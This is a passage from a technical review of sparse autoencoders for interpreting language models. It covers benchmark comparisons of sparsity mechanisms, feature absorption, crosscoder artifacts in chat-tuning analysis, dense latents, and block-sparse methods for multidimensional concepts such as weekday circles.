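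Benchmark scores give more indirect evidence. For *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs with seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M and evaluated them on eight measures. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty did worse than the others on five of the eight. One of those five was feature absorption, in which a general latent is inactive on some cases because more specific latents activate instead. For example, a latent for words that start with "s" might activate on 95% of such words but not on an arbitrary 5%. However, with 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200, ReLU SAEs were the best at detecting a given concept with a single latent.

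The Matryoshka SAE stood out most. It trains nested dictionaries, so a small first group of latents has to reconstruct the activations alone, and so does each larger group that contains it. On Gemma 2 2B, it was the best at detecting and separating concepts at the usual levels of sparsity, although it reconstructed activations less well than TopK and BatchTopK. It uses BatchTopK's rule for selecting latents, so the most distinctive results in the benchmark came from a change to the reconstruction loss. On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka SAE's advantage disappeared in a test that removes an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions.

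Interpretability ratings differ even less between the common mechanisms. Rajamanoharan and colleagues asked five people to rate 405 latents from 81 SAEs on Gemma 2 9B without knowing which mechanism produced each one. The ratings for JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs were similar, and their average automatic scores differed only slightly. With 135 ratings per mechanism, the human study could have missed a modest difference.

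The SAEs differed more clearly in how often their latents were active. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents active on over 10% of tokens, which tended to be harder to interpret. These high-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of each dictionary, or fewer than 80 of about 131,000 latents. None of these scores measures whether the dictionaries contain the same latents, since two SAEs can be equally interpretable but describe different concepts.

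### The same word in different autoencoders

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, came closer to a direct comparison. They studied latents that respond to a single word, such as "Manhattan", and its variants. The word labels the latent, so one can pair latents from different SAEs without comparing their directions.

The SAEs compared were on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and had about 16,000 latents each. The share of latents devoted to single words was between 0.92% and 0.99% for ReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but only 0.38% for Gated SAEs. The first four mechanisms had similar shares, but their latents were not necessarily devoted to the same words.

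Cho and colleagues then removed each latent's contribution and measured how far the word fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. They first compared publicly available BatchTopK SAEs with Google's JumpReLU SAEs, using 627 pairs of latents for the same words in two Gemma models. Removing a BatchTopK latent lowered the word by 278 places on average, compared with 196 for a JumpReLU latent. But the BatchTopK dictionaries were also twice as large, and the two groups of SAEs differed in their training data and other settings, so this comparison doesn't show that competition for a fixed budget makes each latent more important.

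A second comparison, on layer 1 of Gemma 2 2B, matched the number of latents and the training recipe, and the difference went the other way. Across 142 pairs, removing a JumpReLU latent lowered the word's rank by 311 places, compared with 200 for a TopK latent. The evidence for this reversal is weak, since it comes from one layer, has a p-value of 0.036 and involves TopK instead of BatchTopK. The direction also depends on the measure. When Cho and colleagues measured the change in the word's raw score (its logit) instead of its rank, TopK latents with $k = 25$ had almost four times the effect of JumpReLU latents.

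The effect of the training recipe is easier to see when the mechanism stays the same. Cho and colleagues compared two JumpReLU SAEs for the same layer, one from Google and one from an independent developer. On a logarithmic scale, the median damage from removing a latent was 0.51 for Google's SAE and 2.06 for the other, a far clearer difference than the one between TopK and JumpReLU. One likely reason is that Google fixed the length of the decoder directions and the other developer did not. Researchers who compare public collections of SAEs can therefore mistake effects of the training recipe for effects of the mechanism.

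The choice of SAE mattered more for function words than for code and mathematics tokens. For each word in Gemma 2 2B, Cho and colleagues counted how many later layers changed when they removed its latent. Google's JumpReLU SAEs and the BatchTopK SAEs gave similar counts for 93% of the code and mathematics pairs, but only 29% of the function-word pairs. Removing the latent for "al", as in "et al.", reduced the word's raw score by 0.38 with one SAE and by 2.72 with the other. Cho and colleagues did not compare these SAEs with retrained copies, so the disagreement over function words could come from the mechanism, the training recipe or the random start.

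## Can a sparsity mechanism create concepts the model does not have?

When two sparse autoencoders find different concepts in the same language model, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. To find out, researchers need artificial data whose features they know, or a measurement that doesn't depend on the autoencoder. Both methods have revealed latents that correspond to nothing in the data or the model. An example with two features shows how such latents can arise.

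### A compound that costs less

Suppose a model has two perpendicular feature directions of length one, $a_1$ for "dog" and $a_2$ for "poodle". Every poodle is a dog, so the second feature occurs only with the first. If each has strength 1 when present, the activation vector is $a_1$ for most dogs and $a_1 + a_2$ for poodles.

Two different dictionaries can rebuild both vectors exactly. One contains the true directions $a_1$ and $a_2$. The other contains $a_1$ and the compound $c = (a_1 + a_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length one. Both describe an ordinary dog as $1 \cdot a_1$, but they describe a poodle differently:

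| | True dictionary | Compound dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Description of a poodle | $1 \cdot a_1 + 1 \cdot a_2$ | $\sqrt{2} \cdot c$ |
| Total activation (L1) | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents (L0) | 2 | 1 |
| Squared error, TopK with $k = 2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Squared error, TopK with $k = 1$ | 1 | 0 |

The compound dictionary has a lower loss under both an L1 and an L0 penalty. TopK with $k = 2$ gives the two dictionaries the same loss, so training could end at either. With $k = 1$, only the compound dictionary can reconstruct a poodle.

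To use the compound dictionary, the encoder has to keep the first latent inactive on poodles. It can do this with the direction $a_1 - a_2$, which gives an ordinary dog a score of 1 and a poodle a score of 0. An analyst who looked at the inputs that activate this latent would find every dog except poodles, a category that is not among the features in the data.

The compound dictionary works only because poodles are always dogs. If $a_2$ could occur alone, the dictionary could rebuild it only as $\sqrt{2}\,c - a_1$, which is ruled out because activations can't be negative. But a larger dictionary could hold $a_1$, $a_2$ and $c$, and use $c$ whenever both features are present. That would lower either penalty even if the two features were unrelated and only sometimes occurred together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, credit Till with showing in 2024 that SAEs may invent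 features to increase sparsity.

### The letter S in "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect feature absorption because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one. They first produced it on artificial data with four perpendicular features, using an L1-trained SAE with four latents. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only with another, the general latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the two unrelated features.

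They also proved that an L1 penalty favors absorption at every intermediate stage. Let $\delta$ run from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption), with encoder direction $a_1 - \delta a_2$ for the general latent and decoder direction $a_2 + \delta a_1$ for the specific one. On a joint input the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)\,a_1 + (a_2 + \delta a_1) = a_1 + a_2.$$

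Total activation is $2 - \delta$, so any increase in $\delta$ lowers the loss. In this proof, the specific latent's decoder direction can grow longer. If its length is fixed at one, total activation is $(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which also falls as $\delta$ increases, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. Two latents stay active until $\delta$ reaches 1, so a penalty based only on the number of active latents does not favor partial absorption.

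Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE with $k = 2$, trained on 12 features. By the stated probabilities, each input contained 2.14 features on average, but the SAE could activate only two latents per input on average. Representing two features with one latent therefore left a latent available for another feature. The experiment does not show whether absorption would also occur if $k$ were large enough for all the features present, in which case TopK's loss would not favor it.

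Chanin and colleagues used spelling to look for absorption in a language model. A model that can spell "short" has to represent both the word and the fact that it starts with "s", and the word implies the letter. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to recognize first letters directly from the activation vectors of Gemma 2 2B. They then examined Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of JumpReLU SAEs.

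In layer 3, one latent identified words starting with "s" with an F1 score of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the probe classified the word correctly. A different latent, which responded to variants of "short", was active instead. This second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly as much "starts with S" as the main latent normally would.

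Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues took the probe's direction out of this latent, removing what remained of it had no significant effect. So the model used the "starts with S" direction when it spelled "short". The exception for "short" was in the autoencoder's description, so someone who read the main latent as the model's own category would have wrongly attributed the exception to the model.

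"A is for Absorption" counted a token as a case of absorption if the probe correctly classified its first letter, all the main latents for that letter were inactive, and one other latent that partly aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The rate rose with dictionary size and with sparsity. Absorption occurred in every SAE the paper tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs on other models. The measure undercounts absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or the main latent is only weakened. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has by then moved the letter information to a later token.

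### How much does the mechanism matter for absorption?

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues developed a version of the measure that works at every layer and also counts partial and shared absorption. L1-trained SAEs scored poorly on it, as one might expect, because the L1 penalty favors even partial absorption. SAEs with more active latents had less absorption. Absorption increased with dictionary size, though only slightly for the Matryoshka SAE.

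The choice between TopK and JumpReLU makes almost no difference to absorption scores. Zhu and colleagues report scores for both mechanisms on eight combinations of model and layer. The two mechanisms' scores for the same combination never differed by more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, while scores across combinations ranged from 0.47 to 0.78.

A plausible explanation for the Matryoshka result is that the SAE's first small group of latents has to rebuild the activations alone, so a general latent that skips some of its instances causes errors that the specific latents cannot correct. But Shi and colleagues point out that the improvement concerns first letters, and that the Matryoshka SAE did no better than other designs on board games, where researchers know the true features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) adds that Matryoshka designs reduce only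 "hard" absorption, in which the general latent is completely inactive. They remain prone to "soft" absorption, in which the general latent weakens as the specific one strengthens.

The score itself may also be unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's evaluations, and two failed badly. Both test whether removing a few latents removes one concept and leaves others intact, and at some settings their scores fell as the SAEs trained for longer. Chanin did not audit the absorption score, because it measures one specific fault rather than overall quality.

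Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for the opposite outcome, in which one general latent replaces several specific ones. Suppose "apple", "banana" and "pear" have the directions $v + \alpha r_i$, where $v$ is a shared "fruit" direction and the $r_i$ are perpendicular to it and to one another, all of length one. When $k$ fruits are present at once, describing each separately costs $\lambda k$ under an L0 penalty and leaves no error. A single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ and leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

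$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For two fruits and $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. With a single fruit, no penalty is strong enough to force a switch to the general latent.

The formula compares only these two extremes, and a trained dictionary can mix them. In 12 of 16 settings, TopK SAEs trained on artificial data switched from specific to general latents within one budget step of the prediction. In Pythia-160M, the relation between general and specific directions across word families also followed the predicted order. However, pushing the model along a general direction had the same median effect on its predictions as pushing it along a specific one, so the intervention does not single out a "fruit" latent. The theory also requires several fruits in one activation vector, and the researchers could vary that number only by artificially combining stored activations.

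### When the budget is wrong

A budget can distort features even if they do not form a hierarchy. Suppose a Latin-phrase feature of strength 1 is present in 60% of legal texts and 30% of other texts, and the budget leaves no room for a Latin latent. The decoder's offset can add 0.3 of the Latin direction to every reconstruction, which is the average for texts that are not legal. Legal texts average 0.6, so adding another 0.3 of Latin to the "legal" latent's direction lowers their average squared error along the Latin direction from 0.33 to 0.24. If the percentages were swapped, the "legal" latent would gain $-0.3$ of Latin instead.

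Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found both effects in trained SAEs. They generated data from five perpendicular features, with an average of two present at a time, and made one feature positively correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. They then started another SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution and added some of the correlated feature to each of the other four latents. When the correlations were negative, those latents gained a negative amount of the feature. They expect the same in language models, where a latent for French poetry might contain a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

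In a larger test with 50 features, an average of 11 were present. An SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many correct latents, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was mixed. The mixed dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the true directions, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Comparing reconstruction at equal L0, the usual way to rank mechanisms, would thus have ranked the mixed dictionary above the true one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is too low, the true dictionary isn't a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so some small change to it reduces the error.

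The features an SAE learns also depend on how its L0 changes during training. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and gradually moved down to 11 ended with the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved up to 11 kept many wrong ones.

To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, they propose measuring how much the decoder directions overlap. Mixed latents share components, so their directions are less perpendicular. For $m$ latents, the average overlap is

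$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

The researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and looks for the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$. On the artificial data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs often reached the correct L0 without this search, because a wide range of penalty strengths led to an L0 near 11.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near that point also detected labeled concepts best across more than 100 tasks. In Chanin's audit, this kind of test was the most reliable measure examined. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

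They acknowledge that $c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one. In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, the minimum was broad and shallow. The measure also works best when the model's own features are nearly perpendicular. If related concepts have similar directions in the model, a correct dictionary would contain that overlap too, and $c_{\text{dec}}$ could not tell it apart from mixing.

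Other results make a single correct L0 less plausible. Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents at an L0 of 25–50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50–100 in the second half. The best L0 also differed between letters, and rare letters such as "z" did best at the lowest L0. Karvonen and colleagues found no L0 that was best for every task and recommend 50–150 as a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso themselves saw signs that some latents had become purer and others more mixed at an L0 of 750. They suspect this is why JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK at high L0.

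A harder artificial test supports the general warning about low budgets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), also by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, provides data with 16,384 known features, with hierarchies, correlations and overlapping directions among them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used this data to test four designs at $k = 20$ and $k = 100$. The table shows the explained variance and the average cosine similarity between true features and their closest latents.

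| Design | Similarity, $k = 20$ | Similarity, $k = 100$ | Explained variance, $k = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 95% |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 89% |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 89% |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 84% |

All four mechanisms recovered the features better with the larger budget. All except TopK explained most of the variance with latents that matched the true features poorly. The ranking is less certain. JumpReLU is clearly ahead of BatchTopK here at $k = 20$, but in *SynthSAEBench* the two performed almost identically at L0 values of 20 and 25. Training settings probably account for much of the gap.

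### Concepts that seemed to be new in a chat model

Researchers have found that an L1 penalty led to false claims about which concepts a real language model has. The claims were about which concepts a model acquires during chat-tuning, the additional training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant.

Lindsey and others introduced a tool for such comparisons in 2024, the crosscoder. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. For each input, the encoder reads the activation vectors of both models and computes a single list of activations $f_j$. The decoder gives each latent two directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$, and uses them to rebuild the two vectors separately. If a latent is useful for only one model, its direction for the other should shrink to length zero. Lindsey and others therefore classified latents by the relative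 difference in length:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models share the latent. A value near 1 makes it "chat-only", apparently a concept that chat-tuning introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways in which a concept that both models have can end up in the chat-only group. Both come from the L1 penalty, which for a crosscoder is

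$$\lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\right).$$

They call one of these complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, its latent has an activation of 1 whenever the concept is present, and $\lambda = 0.6$. For a true strength $s$, the best decoder length minimizes $(s - \beta)^2 + 0.6\beta$, which gives $\beta = \max(0,\ s - 0.3)$. The chat direction therefore has length 0.7 and the base direction has length 0. The latent then has $\Delta_j = 1$, although the concept is present in the base model. The base model's 0.2 becomes reconstruction error. The same shrinkage makes an ordinary SAE underestimate a latent's activation, but here it makes the concept appear absent from the base model.

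In the other, latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate latents for the two models. If the concept has strength 1 in both models, a single shared latent with two directions of length one has a penalty of $\lambda(1 + 1)$. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with one direction of length one, have the same total penalty. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent, even though the separate latents wrongly suggest that each model has a concept the other lacks.

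BatchTopK should reduce both problems because it has no penalty that shrinks the decoder directions, and because one shared latent uses less of its budget of active latents than two separate ones.

To test the chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each latent's chat direction the base model's activations contain. With $h^{\text{base}}$ as the base model's activation vector, they found the multiple of the latent's contribution that fits it best:

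$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \left\lVert \beta\, f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x) \right\rVert^2.$$

They divided this by the corresponding value for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models.

To find out what had gone wrong with a latent, Minder and colleagues repeated the calculation on two parts of the activation vectors. The error ratio uses the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and a high value indicates complete shrinkage. The reconstruction ratio uses the part it did reconstruct, and a high value indicates latent decoupling, in which other latents represent the concept in the base model. They counted a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio below 0.5.

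They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, both with an L0 of about 100. The L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, substantially more than the BatchTopK crosscoder, but most failed the test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios of about 0.5. Some chat-only latents also had exactly the same direction as a base-only latent, as latent decoupling predicts. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, error ratios were close to zero and no chat-only latent had a reconstruction ratio in the range of the shared ones.

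To compare equal numbers of latents, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest $\Delta_j$. At every cutoff for the two ratios, more of the BatchTopK latents than the L1 latents were chat-specific. The same pattern appeared in Llama 3 models and in models fine-tuned for reasoning and medical knowledge. L1 crosscoders that another group trained independently showed similar faults, so an L1 penalty can produce the same kind of false result in separate training runs.

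The ratios depend on activations alone, so Minder and colleagues also tested how the latents affect behavior. They took the base model's activation vector, added the contributions of selected latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They used KL divergence, which measures the difference between probability distributions, to compare the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal ones. For both crosscoders, adding all the latents reduced the difference by 78% over the first nine tokens measured in each response.

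The two crosscoders thus captured the change in behavior equally well, but $\Delta_j$ identified the latents behind that change only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Among its 3,176 latents, the half with the highest $\Delta_j$ reduced the difference by 50% and the other half by only 6%. Among the L1 latents, those with the highest $\Delta_j$ reduced the difference no more than the rest, and sometimes less. When Minder and colleagues ranked the L1 latents by the two ratios instead, the best half reduced it almost as much as the best BatchTopK half. Some of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were therefore genuine, but they could not be identified from the length of their directions.

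Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents are easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, another to false statements by the user, and another to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% are active mostly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

Even with BatchTopK, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much for behavior over full responses as the part it captured. Minder and colleagues also can't tell a concept that chat-tuning created from an older concept that the chat model now uses in different situations. They studied only the middle layers of small models. Even so, the L1 results show that a sparsity penalty can lead researchers to report a concept as missing from a model that has it.

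### Latents that are active too often

A sparsity mechanism can also make a real variable look like a fault. A latent that is active on a third of all tokens seems like a training failure to someone who expects every concept to be rare. Researchers call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of training. They found the subspace spanned by the dense latents of an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and removed it from the model's activations. An SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. As a control, they removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and dense latents appeared as before. Training an SAE for longer also did not reduce their number. If dense latents were only an artifact of training, new ones should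 have formed after the first removal. Dense latents must therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

The experiment doesn't show that each dense latent is one of the model's variables, and the number of dense latents is misleading. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with nearly the opposite direction. The two latents in each pair cover opposite sides of a single line in activation space, so a count of latents may include one two-sided quantity twice. Zhu and colleagues attribute this splitting to non-negative activations. The pairs appeared in both JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, and in both GPT-2 and Gemma.

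Sun and colleagues identified a role for many of the dense latents. Some track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text. A model needs this information at every token, so there is no reason for the variable to be sparse. In the last layers, some latents raise or lower the probability of all tokens that start with a certain letter. One was active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affected most started with "r".

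Other latents lie in directions that have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts. Removing one of these directions substantially changed how widely the model spread probability over the possible next tokens. The change was much smaller when Sun and colleagues froze the model's normalization step, which rescales activation vectors. This suggests that the model uses the direction to control its confidence. An analyst could not have guessed this function from the text that activates such a latent.

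Another group of opposite pairs, found in the middle layers, is harder to describe as concepts because the pairs seem to represent whatever the text is currently about. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues amplified one side of such a pair while the model wrote, then asked another language model which side's example texts the output resembled. The judge could not decide in 2–5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53–80% when they came from other texts. The pairs had a clear effect within each text but no meaning that carried over between texts, though Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is too abstract to name.

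## What if a concept is a group of directions?

The sparse autoencoders described so far give each latent a single direction. If a model represents a concept in two or more dimensions, no single latent can represent all of it, whichever rule decides which latents stay active. The rule can only affect how the dictionary divides the concept among latents.

### Days of the week on a circle

The standard example comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions in SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time. In one group, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order. Other groups contained circles of months and, in GPT-2, twentieth-century years.

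Two unrelated concepts also span a plane, so finding points that lie in a plane doesn't prove that a concept is two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they could be independent, and dog breeds fail it if each breed has its own direction. A circle passes because its coordinates on any pair of perpendicular axes satisfy $u^2 + v^2 = 1$, so one coordinate determines the other up to its sign, and both are nonzero almost everywhere.

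Real activations meet the definition only approximately, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how closely each group met it. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. Few other high-scoring groups were interpretable, and the researchers could not tell whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The researchers then moved the day's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as substituting the other day's whole vector. GPT-2 has the circle too but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so a model can have the circle without being able to do the arithmetic.

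### How a sparse dictionary cuts up the circle

Suppose the circle has radius 1, Monday is at (1, 0), and each day is 51.4 degrees further around than the last, so Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). Four latents that point right, up, left and down can rebuild every day. Rebuilding Tuesday takes two of them, with a total activation of 1.41. If the dictionary instead has one latent per day, it takes a single latent with an activation of 1.

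As in the poodle example, an L1 penalty, an L0 penalty and a tight TopK budget all favor the description with fewer active latents, which here means one latent for each day of the week. An analyst who read the latents one by one would list seven concepts, though the decoder directions would still be in calendar order.

If a concept fills the whole circle, the number of pieces the autoencoder splits it into depends on the dictionary's size. With $m$ evenly spaced latents and one active at a time, the largest squared error is $\sin^2(180°/m)$, which is 0.19 for seven latents and 0.05 for fourteen. A larger dictionary can keep lowering the error by cutting the circle into narrower arcs, so the number of "concepts" found would partly reflect the number of latents available.

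*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied this for manifolds, meaning smooth curves and surfaces such as circles and spheres. An SAE captures a manifold when a small, fixed set of latents can reconstruct every point on it. In shattering, different latents cover different parts of the manifold and are rarely active together. In dilution, many overlapping latents are active at once and no small set is enough. On artificial data, a TopK SAE shattered the manifolds when few latents could be active (low $k$), captured them best at a $k$ of about 4, and diluted them at high $k$. The sparsity setting alone therefore changed whether a concept looked like one object or many.

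Bhalla and colleagues then trained L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each concept they examined, such as age, temperature, color or day of the week, they added latents in order of how much they improved the reconstruction. On average across concepts and SAE designs, reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the concept spans. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these concepts.

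In plots of the weekday region, TopK latents divided the region by angle, while L1 latents divided it with flat boundaries, as Hindupur and colleagues had predicted from the geometry of the encoders. This is direct evidence that the sparsity mechanism shapes the apparent concepts in a real language model, but it consists only of plots, which don't measure how large the differences are.

Some of the pieces may be concepts in their own right. When the concept was years, most of the SAEs had some latents that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues treat these as parts of a single "years" manifold, but the last digit and the decade are also reasonable variables for a model to have.

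After training, researchers can try to group the latents that belong to the same concept. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that are active together more or less often than their individual frequencies would predict. They included the less frequent pairs because latents that split a circle between them are almost never active together. They estimated these relations with an Ising model, which physicists use for interacting on/off units. It recovered groups for temperature, colors and political bias, and also found a group for measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Comparing decoder directions by similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the groups in a small test with three concepts and three latents for each. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping a workaround and consider it unreliable because many latents respond to a mixture of things.

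### Rivals or coordinates

The alternative is to build groups into the autoencoder. Group-max already has groups, but it keeps only the highest-scoring latent in each. Block sparsity keeps or drops a whole group, called a block, according to the combined size of its scores, usually measured as the square root of the sum of their squares.

Input A from the earlier examples, split into pairs, has the scores (3.0, 2.4), (0.8, 0.5) and (0.3, $-1.0$). Group-max keeps 3.0, 0.8 and 0.3. The lengths of the three pairs are 3.84, 0.94 and 1.04, so a block-sparse rule with a budget of two blocks keeps the first and third pairs whole:

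$$(3.0,\ 2.4,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0.3,\ -1.0).$$

The 2.4, which group-max drops, survives because it belongs to the same block as the 3.0. The $-1.0$ also survives, since a negative score adds as much to a block's length as a positive score of the same size.

Group-max allows only one latent in a group to be active at a time, so the days of the week would need a group of seven latents, one for each day. Two latents are enough under block sparsity, because the latents in a group can be active together and serve as coordinates. Tuesday, for example, is the pair of values (0.62, 0.78).

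### The argument for blocks

The fullest case for blocks comes from Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*. They start from a hypothesis, taken from Bhalla and colleagues, about how networks compose activation vectors:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} m_i, \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i.$$

Each $\mathcal{M}_i$ is the manifold for one concept, and $S$ is the small set of concepts present. A French text about Tuesday would combine a point on the weekday circle with a point on the line for French. If every manifold is a straight line from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

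Under this hypothesis, an autoencoder has to determine which concepts are present and where each one lies on its manifold. Only the first task calls for sparsity. Most texts don't mention a weekday, but when a text mentions Tuesday, there is no reason for either of Tuesday's coordinates on the weekday manifold to be zero.

Fel and colleagues derive a loss by assuming that each manifold fits inside a flat subspace with $b$ dimensions, represented by a block of $b$ latents. A block is inactive with probability $1 - p$. When it is active, its list of activations is equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius $R$. If the reconstruction error is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the most probable code minimizes

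$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big\lVert x - \sum_g z_g D_g \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of active blocks}), \qquad \lambda = \sigma^2 \ln\!\Big(\frac{1-p}{p}\, V\Big),$$

where $z_g$ contains the activations of block $g$, the rows of $D_g$ are its directions, and $V$ is the volume of the ball. This is the L0 penalty with blocks in place of latents. Take $p = 0.01$ and $R = 3$. An active block then costs $6.4\sigma^2$ if it has one dimension, $7.9\sigma^2$ if it has two and $9.3\sigma^2$ if it has three. A two-dimensional concept is therefore cheaper as one block than as two separate latents, which would cost $12.8\sigma^2$.

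Fel and colleagues' derivation matches block sparsity to a sum of *subspaces*, although they conclude that it is the prior that matches a sum of manifolds. The ball gives the center of the weekday circle the same probability as points on the circle. A block can show that weekdays occupy a plane, but the researcher has to plot the points to find the circle. A concept can also need more dimensions than it has degrees of freedom. For example, a helix is a one-dimensional curve, but a block needs at least three latents to contain it.

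Rotating the axes inside a block, and changing the activations to match, leaves the block's contribution to the reconstruction unchanged. The penalty can therefore depend only on the length of the block's activation vector, and a single latent in the block has no meaning of its own. The vector's length measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction identifies the variant. Activations can be negative, because otherwise a two-latent block could cover only part of its plane.

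Fel and colleagues built three autoencoders on this principle, called block-sparse featurizers. The Vanilla version applies TopK to blocks and keeps the $k$ longest. The Grassmannian version selects blocks the same way, but makes the directions within each block perpendicular and reuses the decoder's directions in the encoder. The Group Lasso version penalizes the sum of the block lengths and subtracts a threshold from each length, dropping blocks that fall below zero.

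With a threshold of 1, the Group Lasso version would turn the pair (3.0, 2.4) into (2.2, 1.8). Like L1, it shrinks the activations, but it keeps the ratio between them the same. Tuesday would therefore be represented more weakly, but no closer to Monday. Because the shrinkage remains, researchers who use blocks still have to choose between a budget and a penalty.

### Tests with known manifolds

To test the three versions, Fel and colleagues created 128 features in a 128-dimensional space. Half were straight lines, and the rest were curved shapes such as circles, spheres and helices. Each of the 300,000 training vectors was the sum of four randomly chosen features. For each feature, they found the block that best predicted its presence and measured how much of the feature's variance that block could rebuild ($R^2$).

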